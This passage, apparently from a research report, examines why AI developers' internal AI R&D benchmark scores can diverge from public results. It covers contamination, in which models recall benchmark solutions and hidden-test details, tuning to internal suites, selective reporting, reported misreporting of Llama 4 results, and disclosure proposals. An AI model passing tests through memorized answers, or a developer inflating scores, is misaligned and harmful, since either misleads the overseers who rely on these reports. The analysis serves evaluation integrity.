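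Scores also depend on how testers count timeouts. Arjmandi's system stopped 81 attempts after 20 minutes, and 22 of them had already produced code that passed the tests. Arjmandi counted those 22 as successes, although an early plan for the study would have counted every timeout as a failure. Two testers with the same model, tasks and harness could therefore publish different scores. Public testers also change their methods. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* notes a major upgrade to its harness in February 2026. Epoch AI also runs only 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

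Safeguards can make the public version of a model weaker at AI R&D tasks. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the released model has a safeguard against frontier language-model development that switches to an Opus model. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, writes that Anthropic does not want rivals to use the model for research that could help them train frontier models. An outsider who tests Fable 5 on AI R&D tasks may therefore be measuring an Opus model some of the time. If that model is Opus 4.8, it scores almost 5 points lower on the public index, about four months of progress at the recent rate. Anthropic also replaced the first version of this safeguard within days of the release, so the date of a test could affect its result.

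### Contamination, tuning and saturation

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test for contamination in which GPT-5 had 15 turns per task to draw out what GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized about the benchmark. Each model could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did this for one task when given only the task's ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning showed that it had memorized a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description did not mention.

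Recall of this kind proves exposure but does not show how many points that exposure adds to a score. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends measuring the gap between public and private tasks. Suppose a model scores 80% on 100 public tasks and 65% on 100 new ones of the same kind. The standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so the gap is unlikely to be chance, but the new tasks might be harder. A tester could check by running both sets on an older model whose training ended before the public tasks came out. If its score also drops by about 15 points, the new tasks are harder. If its score stays the same, contamination is the better explanation.

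The same method can reveal tuning to an internal suite. A developer could compare the model's scores on the usual pull-request tasks with its scores on pull requests that staff wrote after its training ended. Even if no one trains on the test itself, the suite's scores will gradually overstate the models' ability if researchers repeatedly choose the training method that scores best on it. Outsiders cannot detect this without new tasks from the developer's codebase, because lower scores on other code could come from a different mix of tasks.

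A public benchmark can saturate so quickly that a comparison with it depends on the month it is made. On SWE-bench Pro, the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Steady progress on an internal suite would have looked slow next to that benchmark during those months and fast soon afterwards.

Public comparisons of Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity skills had two problems. Epoch AI explains that some testers had used the weaker early version, and that many of the benchmarks were nearly saturated, which hid much of the April version's advantage. Testing the April version on the same benchmarks would have fixed only the first problem.

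### Selective reporting and misreporting

A developer can report a flattering score without intending to mislead. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. It compared each model's published score with the scores the model got from a range of reasonable prompts, and most published scores were above the median. The developers may have used the prompt that worked best during development for the score they reported.

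The bias can be large when the developer has many settings to choose from. If scores vary between settings with a standard deviation of 4 points, the best of ten settings will on average score about 6 points above the mean. An outsider who picks one reasonable setting would find a gap of about 6 points on average, even though the developer did get the score it published.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the results for the Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Meta also entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 in LM Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes. That version differed substantially from the one Meta released.

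Epoch AI did not detect this when it reran GPQA Diamond, because its score for Llama 4 Maverick was close to Meta's. Meta's GPQA score may have been accurate even if others were not, so reproducing one benchmark score is weak evidence that the rest are accurate.

To outsiders, honest errors can look the same as deliberate misreporting. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, 19 days after publishing them because it had misconfigured the test. Anthropic also made a mistake when it used the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to set its index. Both companies published corrections, which is some evidence of good faith, but outsiders do not know how many errors remain undiscovered.

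### How much a gap should change a reader's mind

Suppose an outsider starts with a 5% probability that a developer has deliberately misreported a score. Misreporting would produce a visible gap 80% of the time, and the other causes, including honest errors, would produce one 30% of the time. These numbers are invented.

In 1,000 such cases, 50 developers misreport, and 40 of them show a gap. The other 950 do not misreport, but 285 of them show a gap too. Of the 325 gaps, 40 come from misreporting, which is about 12%. In Bayes' formula,

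*P*(misreporting | gap) = (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 0.12.

The gap more than doubles the probability, but an innocent explanation is still about seven times as likely. If innocent causes produced a gap 60% of the time, which is plausible given how many there are, the probability would rise only from 5% to 6.6%.

A further observation helps only if it is much more likely under one explanation than the other. Each row of the table after the first starts from the 12% and adds one observation.

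| Observation | Chance if the developer misreported | Chance otherwise | Probability of misreporting afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gap appears | 80% | 30% | 12% |
| The gap remains when an outsider uses the same tasks, version and harness | 70% | 10% | 50% |
| The gap disappears under those conditions | 30% | 90% | 4% |
| The developer's next model shows a similar gap | 95% | 90% | 13% |

A second gap adds almost no evidence, because an innocent cause of the first, such as a different task mix, would produce the second too. Treating the two gaps as independent would wrongly give a probability of 27%.

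The most useful step is to rerun the developer's own tasks under its own conditions. If the gap remained, an auditor could inspect the logs of the original test. If the published score did not match the logs, which might happen in 60% of cases of misreporting but only 1% of other cases, the probability of misreporting would rise from 50% to about 98%. Measuring the public score more precisely would help much less, because it would not rule out any of the innocent explanations.

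### Why agreement is also limited evidence

In the same example, finding no gap lowers the probability of misreporting from 5% to about 1.5%. But a developer trying to mislead people could choose a figure that fits the public trend. If half of misreported scores showed no gap, finding none would lower the probability only to 3.6%.

Agreement between internal and public results is even weaker evidence about a developer's ability to automate research. Both kinds of test consist mostly of tasks that a computer can grade, so both could show rapid progress while models remained poor at choosing what to study. Contamination can also affect both, since a developer may have trained the model on its own code. Comparing several companies' models on the public test would not expose the problem, because OpenAI found signs that models from all three companies it examined had memorised tasks.

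For an unreleased model, close agreement with the public trend may be a sign that something is wrong. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before its release, while outside testers had GPT-5 for only three weeks. At the recent public rate of progress, a leading developer's unreleased model should be about 7 index points ahead of public models with a six-month lead, and less than 1 point ahead with a three-week lead. If a developer claimed a frontier model was six months ahead of the public but reported a score level with today's best public models, either the claimed lead or the score would probably be wrong.

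A claim that is ahead of the public trend is not suspicious in itself. Outsiders can record the claim and its date, then check it if the developer releases the same version of the model.

### Which benchmarks developers highlight

Two sets of results can also agree because the same company designed both tests. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines which benchmarks developers publicise and who made them. The researchers recorded by hand every benchmark that 11 prominent developers from the United States, Europe and China mentioned in their announcements of 139 models released in 2025. They also sorted the benchmarks by what each one's makers said it measured.

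They found 231 benchmarks. Of these, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in the announcement of just one model. Even the most widely used benchmark, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements. A reader comparing two companies' models would often find few tests in common.

Developers had wholly or partly made 36 of the benchmarks they used to evaluate their own models. OpenAI had made 10 of the benchmarks it highlighted. Just over half of the 36 dated from 2025, so the practice seems to be growing. Developers also described the same benchmark in different ways. LiveCodeBench's makers present it as a coding benchmark, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it did so. Others presented it as a test of reasoning, for example.

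Criticism of a benchmark did not seem to reduce its use. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of the mentions of that benchmark in the announcements came after the estimate.

These findings are consistent with selective reporting but do not prove it. Baack and colleagues could not see results that developers had left out. A developer might use an unusual benchmark because its model has an unusual purpose, or drop an old one because it is saturated. The study also covers only one year, and one researcher did the sorting, although the others reviewed it.

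The study by Baack and colleagues is indirectly relevant to AI R&D, because it excludes system cards, where developers publish most of their results on automating research. None of RE-Bench, MLE-bench, PaperBench and SWE-Lancer is among the 15 most popular benchmarks in the announcements. Only three of those 15 test coding, while ten include mathematics, so an outsider who relied on announcements would learn more about models' mathematical ability than about their ability to do research engineering.

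### Disclosures that would sharpen the check

Scores on the internal suite for older public models from several companies would probably help most, because they would link the suite to the public benchmarks.

Developers could also run a few public benchmarks with the exact model version and harness they use for the internal suite, which would largely rule out two of the eight causes. They could state the number of tasks and attempts and the margin of error, so readers could tell whether chance might explain a gap. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents with 100 tasks, reports margins of 3.3 to 5.5 points and cautions readers against giving much weight to differences below about 5 points. Human baselines would show how a score compares with human performance, though they would not explain a gap.

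The table compares these disclosures with two existing proposals. Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures of AI R&D automation, and the table covers the one about tests of AI working alone. Delaney and colleagues wrote a guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy on the risk reports that developers must prepare under new laws.

| Disclosure | Chan and colleagues | Delaney and colleagues |
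|---|---|---|
| Older public models on the internal suite | No request | Recommend comparisons with public models in general |
| Public benchmarks on the same version and harness | Ask for scores on AI R&D tests; no rule on version or harness | Ask for public benchmarks beside internal tests, with the harness in a technical annex |
| Number of tasks | No request | Ask for full details of methods |
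| Margins of error | No request | Ask developers to state uncertainty and give bounds where possible |
| Human baselines | Ask for them where available, and for time horizons | Ask for comparisons of AI, people and mixed teams |
| Results left out | Warn that developers may omit weak ones | Ask developers to explain omissions |

Delaney and colleagues' proposal is more useful for explaining a gap because its annex would include prompts, harnesses and scoring rules. They also want developers to report what share of software tasks a model can solve in the company's own codebase. This measure would be closer to real work than any public benchmark, but they acknowledge it is hard to define. Each company would have to decide how to count and weight tasks and how much human help to allow, and two companies that made different choices could get very different figures.

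Neither proposal specifically calls for older models' scores on the internal suite. Without those scores, a reader could know exactly how a developer ran its test and still not know whether 60% was surprisingly high.

Naming particular benchmarks in a reporting rule is also risky. Delaney and colleagues recommended SWE-bench Pro in April 2026, following OpenAI's advice in February that developers switch to it. OpenAI later withdrew that advice after auditing the benchmark. A rule that required several current benchmarks and a yearly review would last longer.

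Charnock and colleagues ask for internal models' scores on RE-Bench and SWE-bench Pro, but benchmark scores are not among their four highest priorities. One of those priorities is a broad account of how internal models' abilities differ from those of public models. A company could provide this more easily than benchmark scores, but it would be much harder for an outsider to compare with a public trend.

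### The case for secrecy

Developers have good reason to keep the tasks themselves private, because publishing them would lead to contamination. Outside researchers take the same precaution. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* holds back 76 tasks, and Arjmandi keeps the whole suite private but publishes the grading software and summary results. OpenAI's experience with SWE-bench Verified supports this approach.

The other main argument is that disclosure would help competitors. A set of real training failures could reveal how a company builds its models, and a detailed harness could show rivals how to get better results from their own models. Charnock and colleagues add that information about a new model could reveal a training run long before release. They suggest publishing such information after a short delay. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some confidential measures and publish only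 industry totals.

These arguments are much weaker for the number of tasks, the number of attempts and the margin of error. A competitor would gain almost nothing from knowing whether OpenAI's pull-request test had 100 tasks or 1,000. Scores for older public models would also reveal little, because competitors can already test those models themselves. Running those models on the suite would take staff time and computing power, though usually far less than designing the suite did.

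More disclosure would not guarantee honesty. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to verify a report without access to the models and the systems around them. They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because regulators could later use a false report against them. A developer that invented one score could also invent margins of error and results for older models. But outsiders could compare the older models' results with those models' public scores, which the developer does not control.
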